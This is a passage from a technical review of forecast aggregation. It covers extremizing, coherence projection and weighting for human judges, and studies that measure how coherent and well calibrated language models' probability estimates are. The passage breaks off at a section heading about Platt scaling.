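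The right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In the 2015 model, an event happens if the total of many small pieces of evidence is positive. Each forecaster sees a share $\delta$ of the evidence, and any two have a fraction $\lambda$ of what they see in common. The best combination converts the probabilities to z-scores (the corresponding points on a standard normal curve), averages them and multiplies by

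$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}.$$

Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence and both answer 60%. The combined forecast should be 75% if they see none of the same evidence, 64% if half of what each sees is shared, and 60% if they see exactly the same evidence.

### Results from the Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament in 2011 with 100 to 150 questions a year. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of forecasters and each year selected the best 1% as "superforecasters". Satopää and colleagues tested their method on forecasts that 44 superforecasters made in the second year. The questions covered 123 events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date, and 23 of the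 events happened. Each event had 24 forecasts on average.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.132 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.128 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Average of z-scores | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Average of z-scores, extremized | 0.123 | 0.020 | 0.049 |

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. Apart from rounding, the Brier score equals the calibration term, minus resolution, plus 0.152, which is the Brier score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate.

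Extremizing the z-scores lowered the Brier score by 0.005, or about 4%. The method improved calibration and also resolution, which a one-to-one pointwise map cannot improve. It estimated $\delta$ and $\lambda$ separately for each event from the forecasts alone, so the amount of extremizing varied between events. The gain is small, only 23 of the events in the test happened, and Satopää and colleagues offered the test as a demonstration of their model, not a full evaluation.

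Other studies of the project's data found that extremizing generally improved averaged forecasts, but those from teams of superforecasters often needed little or none. Under the model, this is because team members knew a lot and shared information, so each forecast already contained most of what the group knew. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also needed less extremizing.

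The tournament's scoring rule complicates comparisons between teams. It averaged the daily Brier scores while a question was open, and a question closed as soon as the event happened. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and no chance afterwards. Under a proper rule, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecaster who states 60% and 0.2625 for one who states 75%. Under daily averaging, if both switch to 0% at the halfway point, the expected penalties are 0.168 and 0.150. Overstating the probability lowers the expected penalty because, if the event doesn't happen, the early penalties are averaged with many later days at zero.

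Good Judgment may have gained from this rule, but its median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the other research teams. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* concludes that the project would still have won even if 10 to 20 points of that lead came from the rule. The superforecaster comparison in the table used the ordinary Brier score on one combined forecast per event, so daily averaging didn't affect it.

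### Where the slope of √3 comes from

The slope of $\sqrt{3}$ in the election example comes from a theorem about combining experts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider $k$ experts who estimate a number, such as next year's economic growth. Each sees part of the evidence and reports the correct expected value given that part. The person combining the reports also knows the prior, which is the best estimate without any of this evidence, but doesn't know how the experts' evidence overlaps. The combined estimate moves the average away from the prior by a factor $d$:

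$$X = \text{prior} + d\,(\text{average} - \text{prior}).$$

Someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve a lower expected squared error than the prior. Neyman and Roughgarden look for the $d$ that guarantees the largest share of this reduction, however the evidence is distributed.

Without further assumptions, no method guarantees anything. Suppose two experts each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and the question is whether the results differ. Both experts always answer 50%, even though together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes, which formalizes the idea that evidence has diminishing returns. It requires that when any two groups of experts are both given one more expert's evidence, the first group can predict the second group's estimate at least as well as before.

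Under this condition, the experts must either disagree substantially, in which case averaging helps a lot, or already be fairly accurate. The proof expresses this trade-off with a number $t$ that can be chosen freely. For large $k$, the guaranteed share is approximately

$$\frac{t\,d^2}{k}, \qquad \text{where } d = \frac{8t}{4t^2+1}.$$

The share is largest when $t = \sqrt{3}/2$, which gives $d = \sqrt{3}$ and a share of about $2.60/k$. Their guarantee for the plain average is about $1.87/k$. The best factor is smaller with fewer experts, about 1.29 for two, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten.

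The factor is a compromise between very different cases. The right factor is $k$ if the quantity is the sum of $k$ independent pieces of evidence with mean zero and each expert sees one, but 1 if all the experts see the same evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden note that their value agrees with the empirical findings in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015).

The theorem doesn't justify multiplying one model's log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$. For a single expert, its formula gives $d = 1$, which means no extremizing. Repeated answers from one model to the same prompt rest on the same evidence, so averaging them doesn't justify extremizing either. An underconfident model may still need sharpening, but the operator has to estimate the slope from that model's record.

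The theorem's adjustment also moves forecasts away from the prior rather than away from 50%. In a three-way election with a prior of one third for each candidate, it raises a 40% forecast to 45%, whereas multiplying the log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$ lowers it to 33%.

Because the theorem's adjustment is linear, it also preserves the total. The election forecast of 60%, 25% and 15% becomes 79.5%, 18.9% and 1.6%, which sum to 100%. But any candidate originally below 14.1% would get a negative probability. The method therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result that no event-by-event rule can sharpen every forecast and always remain coherent.

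### Making human judges coherent

Predd and colleagues measured how projection changes human forecasts in five existing data sets. Business students at Rice University had judged stock prices, and other Rice students economic indicators. Two groups of basketball fans had judged events in a Houston Rockets game, one game per group, and Houston homeowners had judged local house prices and pollution. Every participant gave probabilities for 34 events. Ten were simple, and the other 24 joined two simple events with "and" or "or", sometimes negating one of the two.

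The table gives average Brier scores per judge. For the last two columns, Predd and colleagues replaced each judge's answers with the panel's combined answers to the same questions.

| Panel | Judges | Original answers | Each judge made coherent | Plain average | Coherent combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
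| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Across the five panels, making each judge coherent lowered the mean score from 0.267 to 0.232. Plain averaging lowered it to 0.225, and the coherent combination lowered it to 0.209, an improvement of about 0.016 over plain averaging. The improvement was largest for stocks, at 0.041. That panel's questions drew on 30 simple events instead of 10, so fewer judges answered the same question, but the coherent combination could also use answers to logically related questions.

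Predd and colleagues also subtracted the average probability given to events that didn't happen from the average given to events that did, a measure the domination theorem doesn't cover. Making each judge's probabilities coherent increased this difference in all five panels, including from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for Houston. Moving overconfident answers toward the middle would have reduced the difference, so projection did more than that.

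Coherent forecasts can still be biased. In *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Miller, Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 19,000 people about state results. Supporters of each party gave their own candidate higher probabilities, but these biases largely balanced out across the group. Projection could not have corrected an individual partisan's answers if they were biased but coherent.

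### Giving coherent judges more weight

Coherence weighting changes how much a judge's answers count, rather than the answers themselves as projection does. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009) argued in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty* that more coherent judges should get larger weights. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested weights based on judges' likely credibility, using nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US election from about 16,000 people. The weighted method was more accurate than projection with equal weights.

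One common weight is $e^{-\beta\iota}$, where $\iota$ is the distance between a judge's answers and their projection, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method penalizes incoherence. Suppose two people give probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The first person knows the answer and gives 100%, 0% and 100%. The second gives 50% each time, which projection changes to 33%, 33% and 67%. With equal weights, the average for Armstrong is 67%. Coherence weighting raises it to 71% with $\beta = 1$ and to 96% with $\beta = 10$. But if the first person were just as certain that it was Aldrin, weighting with $\beta = 10$ would lower the average for Armstrong to 2%.

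*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* tested such weights on 58 psychology students who judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. In one experiment, 30 students judged one statement on every topic before returning to the first topic. In the other, 28 students judged all four statements on a topic in a row.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to separate the effect of weighting from that of projection. They projected every student's answers first, then compared weighted with equal-weighted averages in simulated groups of up to 100. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error by up to 21.4%. The benefit was larger when related statements were presented far apart. Students could not then make their answers agree just by remembering earlier ones, so coherence was better evidence that they knew the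 answer.

This gain would probably look smaller under a proper score, because forecasters can reduce their expected absolute error by overstating their certainty. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 80% has an expected error of 0.32, while a forecast of 100% has one of only 0.20. Collins and colleagues observed that strong weighting often selected judges who were both coherent and certain, so it acted much like extremizing. These judges were usually right, but their errors were large when they were wrong.

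Coherence on a topic also predicted a student's accuracy on that topic much better than it predicted accuracy on other topics. When Collins and colleagues based the weights on coherence in the other 59 topics, the gain was small with spaced questions and almost disappeared with grouped ones. An operator choosing the more accurate of two forecasters should therefore not rely only on their average coherence.

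Coherence can be a better guide when the task is to apply the rules of probability. In four further experiments, 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, and weighting their answers by coherence cut the error by up to 38.0%. Under the strongest weighting, however, the average error in one condition was higher for simulated groups of 100 judges than for groups of 25. The larger groups were more likely to include one of four participants who had answered 50% to everything. Those answers happened to be coherent, so they received heavy weight.

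### Are coherent people more accurate?

In 1994 Wright and colleagues concluded that differences in people's coherence might not predict differences in their accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that the early experiments were too small to detect a modest relationship and measured coherence and accuracy in incompatible ways. The accuracy score squared each error, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel, whereas the coherence score averaged the errors, so a probability total that was 10 points too high cancelled one that was 10 points too low.

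Later studies did find correlations between coherence and accuracy, including one on predictions of the 2011 baseball championship. Superforecasters also did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. But the project selected superforecasters for their accuracy and put them in teams, so the comparison doesn't show that becoming more coherent would make someone more accurate. These studies also measured overall accuracy, and a coherent person could be more accurate without being better calibrated.

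Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) found no correlation between the consistency and the accuracy of people's beliefs about prostate cancer screening. They asked 125 academics, almost all economists, to estimate how common the disease is, how reliable the test is, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer. They then checked whether each person's estimates were consistent under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. The most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

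### Does incoherence cost people anything?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people. Among 107 articles, they found no study in which someone repeatedly exploited a person's inconsistent choices, as in a Dutch book. They also searched for articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Of the 1,036 results, only four tested whether the inconsistency cost people money, and in those studies people mostly learned to avoid the losses. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading against the participants.

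Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved closer attention, a study in which people divided hypothetical bets in a way that violated the conjunction rule. An earlier experiment had found similar behaviour with real payoffs.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful doesn't show it is harmless. Researchers may have considered the harm too obvious to test, or failed to publish studies that found none. Most of the searches also concerned inconsistent preferences, so they provide little evidence about incoherent probabilities.

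Their strongest argument concerns accuracy. Someone who gives a 1% probability that HIV causes AIDS and a 99% probability that it doesn't is coherent but dangerously wrong. Similar beliefs in the South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives 99.9% that HIV causes AIDS and 1% that it doesn't is incoherent but far closer to the truth.

This example shows that accuracy can matter much more than coherence, though incoherence still does some harm. Projection would change the second person's answers to 99.45% and 0.55%, reducing the total Brier penalty from 0.000101 to 0.000061. For the participants in Predd and colleagues' five panels, whose answers were much less coherent, the average improvement was 0.035 per question.

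Another objection is that people can't check all their beliefs for consistency. A set of 150 beliefs contains 11,175 pairs, and comparing pairs can miss contradictions among three or more beliefs. Philosophers including Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have answered by extending the accuracy argument to people who can be only approximately coherent. The geometry of the Brier score supports them, because moving incoherent answers part of the way toward the nearest coherent ones lowers the total penalty whatever happens. People can therefore gain from becoming more coherent even if they never become fully so.

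### Recalibration and projection on the same forecasts

Satopää and colleagues tested extremizing, and Predd and colleagues tested projection, so these experiments don't compare the two treatments directly. Collins and colleagues suggest adding extremizing to coherence weighting but don't test the combination. The benefits of the two methods might overlap, since strong coherence weighting already favours extreme answers.

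The scores of Predd and colleagues' panels do allow a partial comparison. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score can't exceed 0.25, because it is the average of $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the observed frequency for each stated probability. The original scores for stocks and Houston were 0.309 and 0.318, so these judges must have been miscalibrated. Replacing every answer with 50%, a crude recalibration, would have lowered both scores to 0.25. Making each judge's answers coherent lowered them only to 0.273 and 0.257.

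For these individual judges, correcting calibration was therefore more useful than correcting coherence, although answering 50% to every question would have discarded all their information. The coherent combination of the panel's answers kept some of that information and scored 0.245 for stocks and 0.220 for Houston, both below 0.25.

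## Measurements of coherence and calibration in language models

The students in Collins and colleagues' reanalysis could make related answers agree by remembering earlier ones. A language model that gets each question in a new session can't, so its answers are coherent only if the numbers it produces separately agree. Researchers have used such sessions to measure how coherent models are and to test whether more coherent models forecast better.

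### Betting against stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns, using 100 combinations of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. Each prompt listed the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in a given range. Alone or combined, four basic ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 give 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible.

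They then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$ and $b_i$ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. As before, $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if not. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds the stakes that make the bettor's lowest profit as high as possible:

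$$\max_b \; \min_j \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

Total stakes must be limited because the bettor could otherwise double any profit by doubling every bet. In the earlier example, a model's probabilities for two neighbouring ranges added up to 3.3 points less than its probability for the combined range. The bettor does best by buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the combined one. The profit is a third of the discrepancy, or 0.011, whatever happens to the stock.

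OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Its profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding can't explain these profits, since the models gave four decimal places and rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average of 0.199, almost 100 times as high. Because the profit equals the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average.

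The models' Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. This is partly because a coherent model has a guaranteed profit of zero, while even the best possible forecaster of daily returns has a Brier score well above zero. If scaled returns followed a normal curve and nobody could predict them any better, the best possible average Brier score over the 14 events would be about 0.205. Most of each model's score therefore comes from uncertainty that no model could remove. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by coherence, but only 32 by Brier score.

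The calculation doesn't need actual outcomes, so it also works for events that are years away. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about the return on a single day two, five or ten years later, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

Incoherence also depends on how closely the questions are connected. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions about two stocks. Some sets included all the joint events that add up to one of the single-stock events, while in others every such sum was missing at least one joint event. The average profit was about 0.001 higher for the complete sets. For questions about one stock on two days, the increase was 0.002. A test that asks only about events and their negations can therefore make a model look more coherent than it is.

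### Asking questions together or separately

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence. Pairing events when neither implied the other made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference on questions about politics, economics and other current events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules: equivalent descriptions must get the same probability, the probabilities in a partition must sum to 100%, and an event must be at least as probable as any event nested within it. Across separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model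 and rule. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and about 3% (one scenario in 30) for Gemma-4-31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs shared across conversations.

The decision model Jev didn't benefit in the same way. Li and colleagues sent it ten related questions in a single request, and its answers differed by an average of 1.2 percentage points from those it gave when each question was sent separately. Repeating an identical request changed the answers by the same amount. Asking related questions in one request therefore helps only if the model uses one answer when it produces another.

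Answers that agree within a conversation can still be inaccurate. Asking about the candidates together also helps little when an assistant's users ask about them in separate sessions, unless the assistant generates the related questions itself.

Separate sessions also let irrelevant details affect each answer. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven remarks to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most remarks made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. One of the most damaging was a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. If such a remark pulls every answer toward 70%, it raises the total for an event and its complement. Moving answers of 40% and 60% a tenth of the way toward 70% gives 43% and 61%, which sum to 104%.

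A relevant news headline about the company also made the answers much less coherent, as did instructions to count how often past returns had fallen in each range. Supplying the counts made the answers more coherent, perhaps because every session then started from the same numbers.

Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its contradictions were therefore mostly stable, and an operator couldn't remove them by asking again.

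### How the method of reading a probability changes the result

Jev's developer, TypeSafe, sells it for calibrated decisions. Li and colleagues compared it with Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items. Each item has three possible labels, and exactly one applies. For 100 items, the labels describe whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, they describe whether medical research passages support a "yes", support a "no" or are inconclusive. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not.

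Qwen's probabilities were read both from the tokens for "yes" and "no" and from the numbers it wrote out. The table covers 480 pairs, each consisting of a statement and its negation.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, verbalized probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 100% | 6.4 points | 29.3 points | 12.2 points |
| Pairs more than 10 points off | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
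| Pairs with both answers above 50% | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 50% | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation erred in opposite directions depending on how the researchers read them. Its token probabilities usually summed to less than 100%. For example, it gave an average of 11% to "the label is entailment" and 42% to "the label is not entailment", which is 47 points short. Its verbalized probabilities more often summed to more than 100%. A comparison between two models can therefore depend on how their probabilities are read as much as on the models. Qwen's verbalized answers had a smaller share of pairs more than 10 points off than Jev's, although their average error was almost twice as large.

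Random variation explains little of Jev's incoherence. Li and colleagues asked every question twice and estimated that a coherent model with the same variation would have a negation gap of only 1.3 points. Sensitivity to wording may explain more. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 6.0 points on average, about as much as Jev's negation gap.

Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a question has no fixed list of answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "A computer is not an airplane." One small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.55% after "A computer is not an", because many other words would also complete the sentence correctly. The low probability doesn't show whether the sentence is true, so Richardson and colleagues adjust token probabilities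 for the number of plausible continuations before they test logical relations. Even after this adjustment, larger models satisfied some of the relations less often than smaller ones.

### Confidence that only looks coherent

A model that is nearly certain of everything can pass some coherence tests trivially. Matta and colleagues measured a Qwen model's confidence in its answers to two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where a certain novelist was born. They compared this with its confidence when the prompt supplied the answer to the first step. Supplying that answer should make the question easier, so they expected confidence to be at least as high.

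Confidence based on agreement among sixteen samples violated this rule on 31% of the questions, compared with 4.9% for verbalized confidence. Verbalized confidence also came closer to the multiplication rule, with an average error of 0.060 compared with 0.257. But almost all the verbalized answers were close to 100%, and answers that are all close to 100% nearly satisfy the multiplication rule automatically.

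In other tests, when the model gave different answers to the same question across samples, it was often almost certain of each one. The sum of its verbalized confidences in the distinct answers differed from 100% by an average of 506 percentage points, whereas the shares of samples giving each answer sum to 100% by construction. The root-mean-square calibration error was 0.778 for verbalized confidence and 0.251 for agreement among samples.

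The 31% may overstate the model's incoherence, however. Suppose a model is 90% sure that the novelist was born in France, and so gives "Paris" 90%. The novelist was actually born in Kazakhstan, so the easier version asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, and the model gives "Astana" 60%. These answers are coherent, because the easier question is based on a birthplace the model considered unlikely. Yet the test counts the fall from 90% to 60% as a violation. The rule applies only when the model reaches its answer to the full question through the correct first step. The same objection applies to the test of the multiplication rule.

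Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own tests. A model that gave every label one third and every complement two thirds would satisfy all the rules, but its probabilities would contain no information about the item. They therefore also checked how often the label with the highest probability was correct, which was 64% of items for Jev and 56% for Qwen's token probabilities.

### When answers are pulled toward 50%

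Some incoherence follows a simple pattern that recalibration could partly correct. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths found this pattern in early 2024 when they tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather. The size of the error depended on how many probabilities were on each side of the equation being tested. For example, the probabilities of "A" and "B but not A" tended to add up to more than the probability of "A or B". People make the same errors, and the errors were smaller in the larger models.

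Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, start from coherent probabilities but pull each one toward 50%. A simple version of this pull is

$$f(p) = kp + \frac{1-k}{2},$$

where $k$ is between 0 and 1. The map adds $(1-k)/2$ for every probability, so a side with one more probability than the other gains that much extra. An event and its negation still sum to 1, but a partition of three sums to more than 1.

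Jev's averages partly fit this pattern. A third of the single labels are correct, and Jev gave them an average of 38%, which corresponds to $k = 0.72$. With the same $k$, the averages for "either Y or Z" and "not X" should both be 62%. Jev's averages were 62.4% for "either Y or Z" and 67.4% for "not X".

The pull is a pointwise map, so reversing it would restore the original coherent probabilities. The earlier proof that only the identity preserves addition applies to answers that are already coherent. If a model hedges in this way, recalibration can therefore improve both calibration and coherence.

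For Jev, the same correction would make the probabilities in a typical set of three labels add up to about 100%, since Platt scaling with a slope of 1.42 and no intercept turns 38% into 33.3%. But it would also widen the gap between "X" and "not X" in the middle of the scale, where the gap was already largest. The gap averaged 14 points when Jev gave the label between 30% and 70%, but only 2 points when the probability was at most 10% or at least 90%.

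### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

Newer models don't seem to share one simple distortion. *Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability, which computes an event's probability from the different ways it could come about. In one item, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from their track records how reliable they are. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. Its overall chance of closing is therefore

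$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.$$

The study obtained each of these probabilities in a separate session and measured the difference, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the one calculated from its other answers. Near 50%, a log-odds difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A gap can arise because the model's answers change with the wording, or because they contradict each other under every wording. To separate the two, the study asked some questions in three wordings. If $\bar r$ is a question's average gap over the three and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between wordings, noise still adds $\sigma^2/3$ to the expected value of $\bar r^2$. Subtracting it gives the persistent part:

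$$(\text{persistent gap})^2 = \text{average of } \bar r^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}.$$

For example, gaps of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 under the three wordings average to zero, which suggests noise, while a gap of 0.3 under all three suggests a persistent contradiction.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Noise between wordings | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
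| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

(The persistent gap is a root-mean-square, which gives large gaps more weight, so it can exceed the average gap.)

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but much more of Gemini's was persistent, so averaging over several wordings would help GLM more. The estimates of persistent gaps are uncertain because they rest on only 83 cases. Their 95% intervals exclude zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

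All the models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler problems that stated every probability. The largest gaps came from claims that combined several statements whose uncertainty was described in words such as "usually". Haiku's average gap on these claims was 0.80.

Longer reasoning didn't predict greater coherence. GPT and Opus used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer and were the most coherent, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so the study also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning produced neither larger nor smaller gaps.

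### Are more coherent models more accurate?

Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, incoherence and Brier scores had a rank correlation of 0.91. Based on the averages in the table above, the seven models' gaps and errors had a rank correlation of roughly 0.85. In both studies, the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

Coherence and Brier score are bound to be somewhat connected, because projecting any incoherent forecast onto the nearest coherent one would lower its Brier score. Mistral's answers were an average distance of 0.199 from coherence, so projecting them would have lowered its total penalty on each set of 14 questions by an average of at least 0.199², or about 0.04. That is 0.0028 per question, about a seventh of the difference between the best and worst Brier scores in the study. The true reduction could be larger, because this calculation counts only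 one answer in each set.

Coherence and accuracy were less consistently related in older models. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They used questions from prediction platforms and questions generated from news articles. For each of ten rules, they measured the profit a bettor could guarantee and correlated it with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

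| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording leaves the probability unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no more probable than one it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A and B sum to the same as "A and B" and "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
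| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Multiplication rule for two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Multiplication rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the multiplication rule predicted accuracy best on the platform questions and close to best on the news questions. For negation, the easiest rule to test, the correlation with accuracy had opposite signs on the two sets. Paleka and colleagues also used a measure that compares the forecasts with those of a forecaster that repeatedly samples a coherent model of the world. This raised the correlation for the law of total probability on platform questions from 0.20 to 0.77. The individual correlations are imprecise because the study had few forecasters and excluded any that did worse than answering 50% every time.

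Such correlations can help someone choose between models when the outcomes are not yet known. They don't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, because more capable models may be better at both. To check this, Paleka and colleagues compared Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The correlations were 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions, lower than those for the multiplication rule, so general ability, as this exam measures it, doesn't explain the whole relationship. But ArbitrageForecaster, a system they built to make one model's answers more coherent, didn't reliably improve that model's accuracy.

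The correlation of 0.91 has limitations. Ten of the 15 models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and models from one company may share training methods and data. Several models' training data also extended past the test dates. A model that reproduced the actual returns from its training data would be both coherent and accurate, which would strengthen the correlation without providing evidence about forecasting.

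A correlation between coherence and accuracy across models does not predict what recalibration will do to any one of them. Suppose three models have incoherence of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and Brier scores of 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. If recalibration doubles each model's incoherence and lowers each Brier score by 0.01, every model becomes less coherent and more accurate. The rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score is still 1, because the more coherent models are still the more accurate ones.

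### Using contradictions to find errors

A model's contradictions can help identify its unreliable answers. In *Latent Coherence*, the rank correlation between a question's gap and the error of its direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62 for every model. Direct answers with gaps above 0.5 had errors two to five times as large as those with gaps of at most 0.1.

If a model's direct answer is 60% and the answer assembled from its other answers is 40%, at least one must be 10 points or more from the truth, but the contradiction doesn't show which. When the gap was large, the assembled answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but in only 28% for Haiku. Across all the questions, the assembled answer was better less than half the time for every model. An operator would need outcome data for a particular model before deciding which of its answers to change.

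### Is a coherent model better calibrated?

The Brier score depends on more than calibration, so the correlations with accuracy can't show whether more coherent models are better calibrated.

Incoherence and miscalibration can occur together, as they did in Jev's average of 38% for single labels. But Li and colleagues also found that Qwen's answers could contradict each other even when their average was almost exactly right. Its verbalized probabilities for single labels averaged 34%, but the sum of its answers for a label and its negation differed from 100% by 12 points on average.

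Matta and colleagues state in their abstract that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged, but one of their experiments contradicts this. When they told an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model to reason step by step, its calibration error fell by 22%, from 0.271 to 0.212, and its violation of the multiplication rule fell by 41%, from 0.244 to 0.144. Its sensitivity to rewording hardly changed. In a comparison of two 70-billion-parameter models, however, the one with additional training on human preferences was better calibrated but violated the multiplication rule more.

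Their results for individual models don't settle the question either. Across the five models with figures for calibration error and both rules, the rank correlation with calibration error is 0.6 for violations of the multiplication rule and −0.5 for violations of nesting. Five models are too few to distinguish either correlation from chance, and the reported standard errors imply that the nesting rates are based on only about 14 to 40 questions per model.

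## Experiments that recalibrate or reconcile the same forecasts

To see what recalibration does to a model's forecasts, researchers have to adjust one set of forecasts and score it again, because comparing different models can't show this. AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, did this in two papers with the same correction, a Platt slope of $\sqrt{3}$. The correction made the forecasts more accurate in the earlier paper and less accurate in the later one.

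### Platt scaling in the AIA Forecaster

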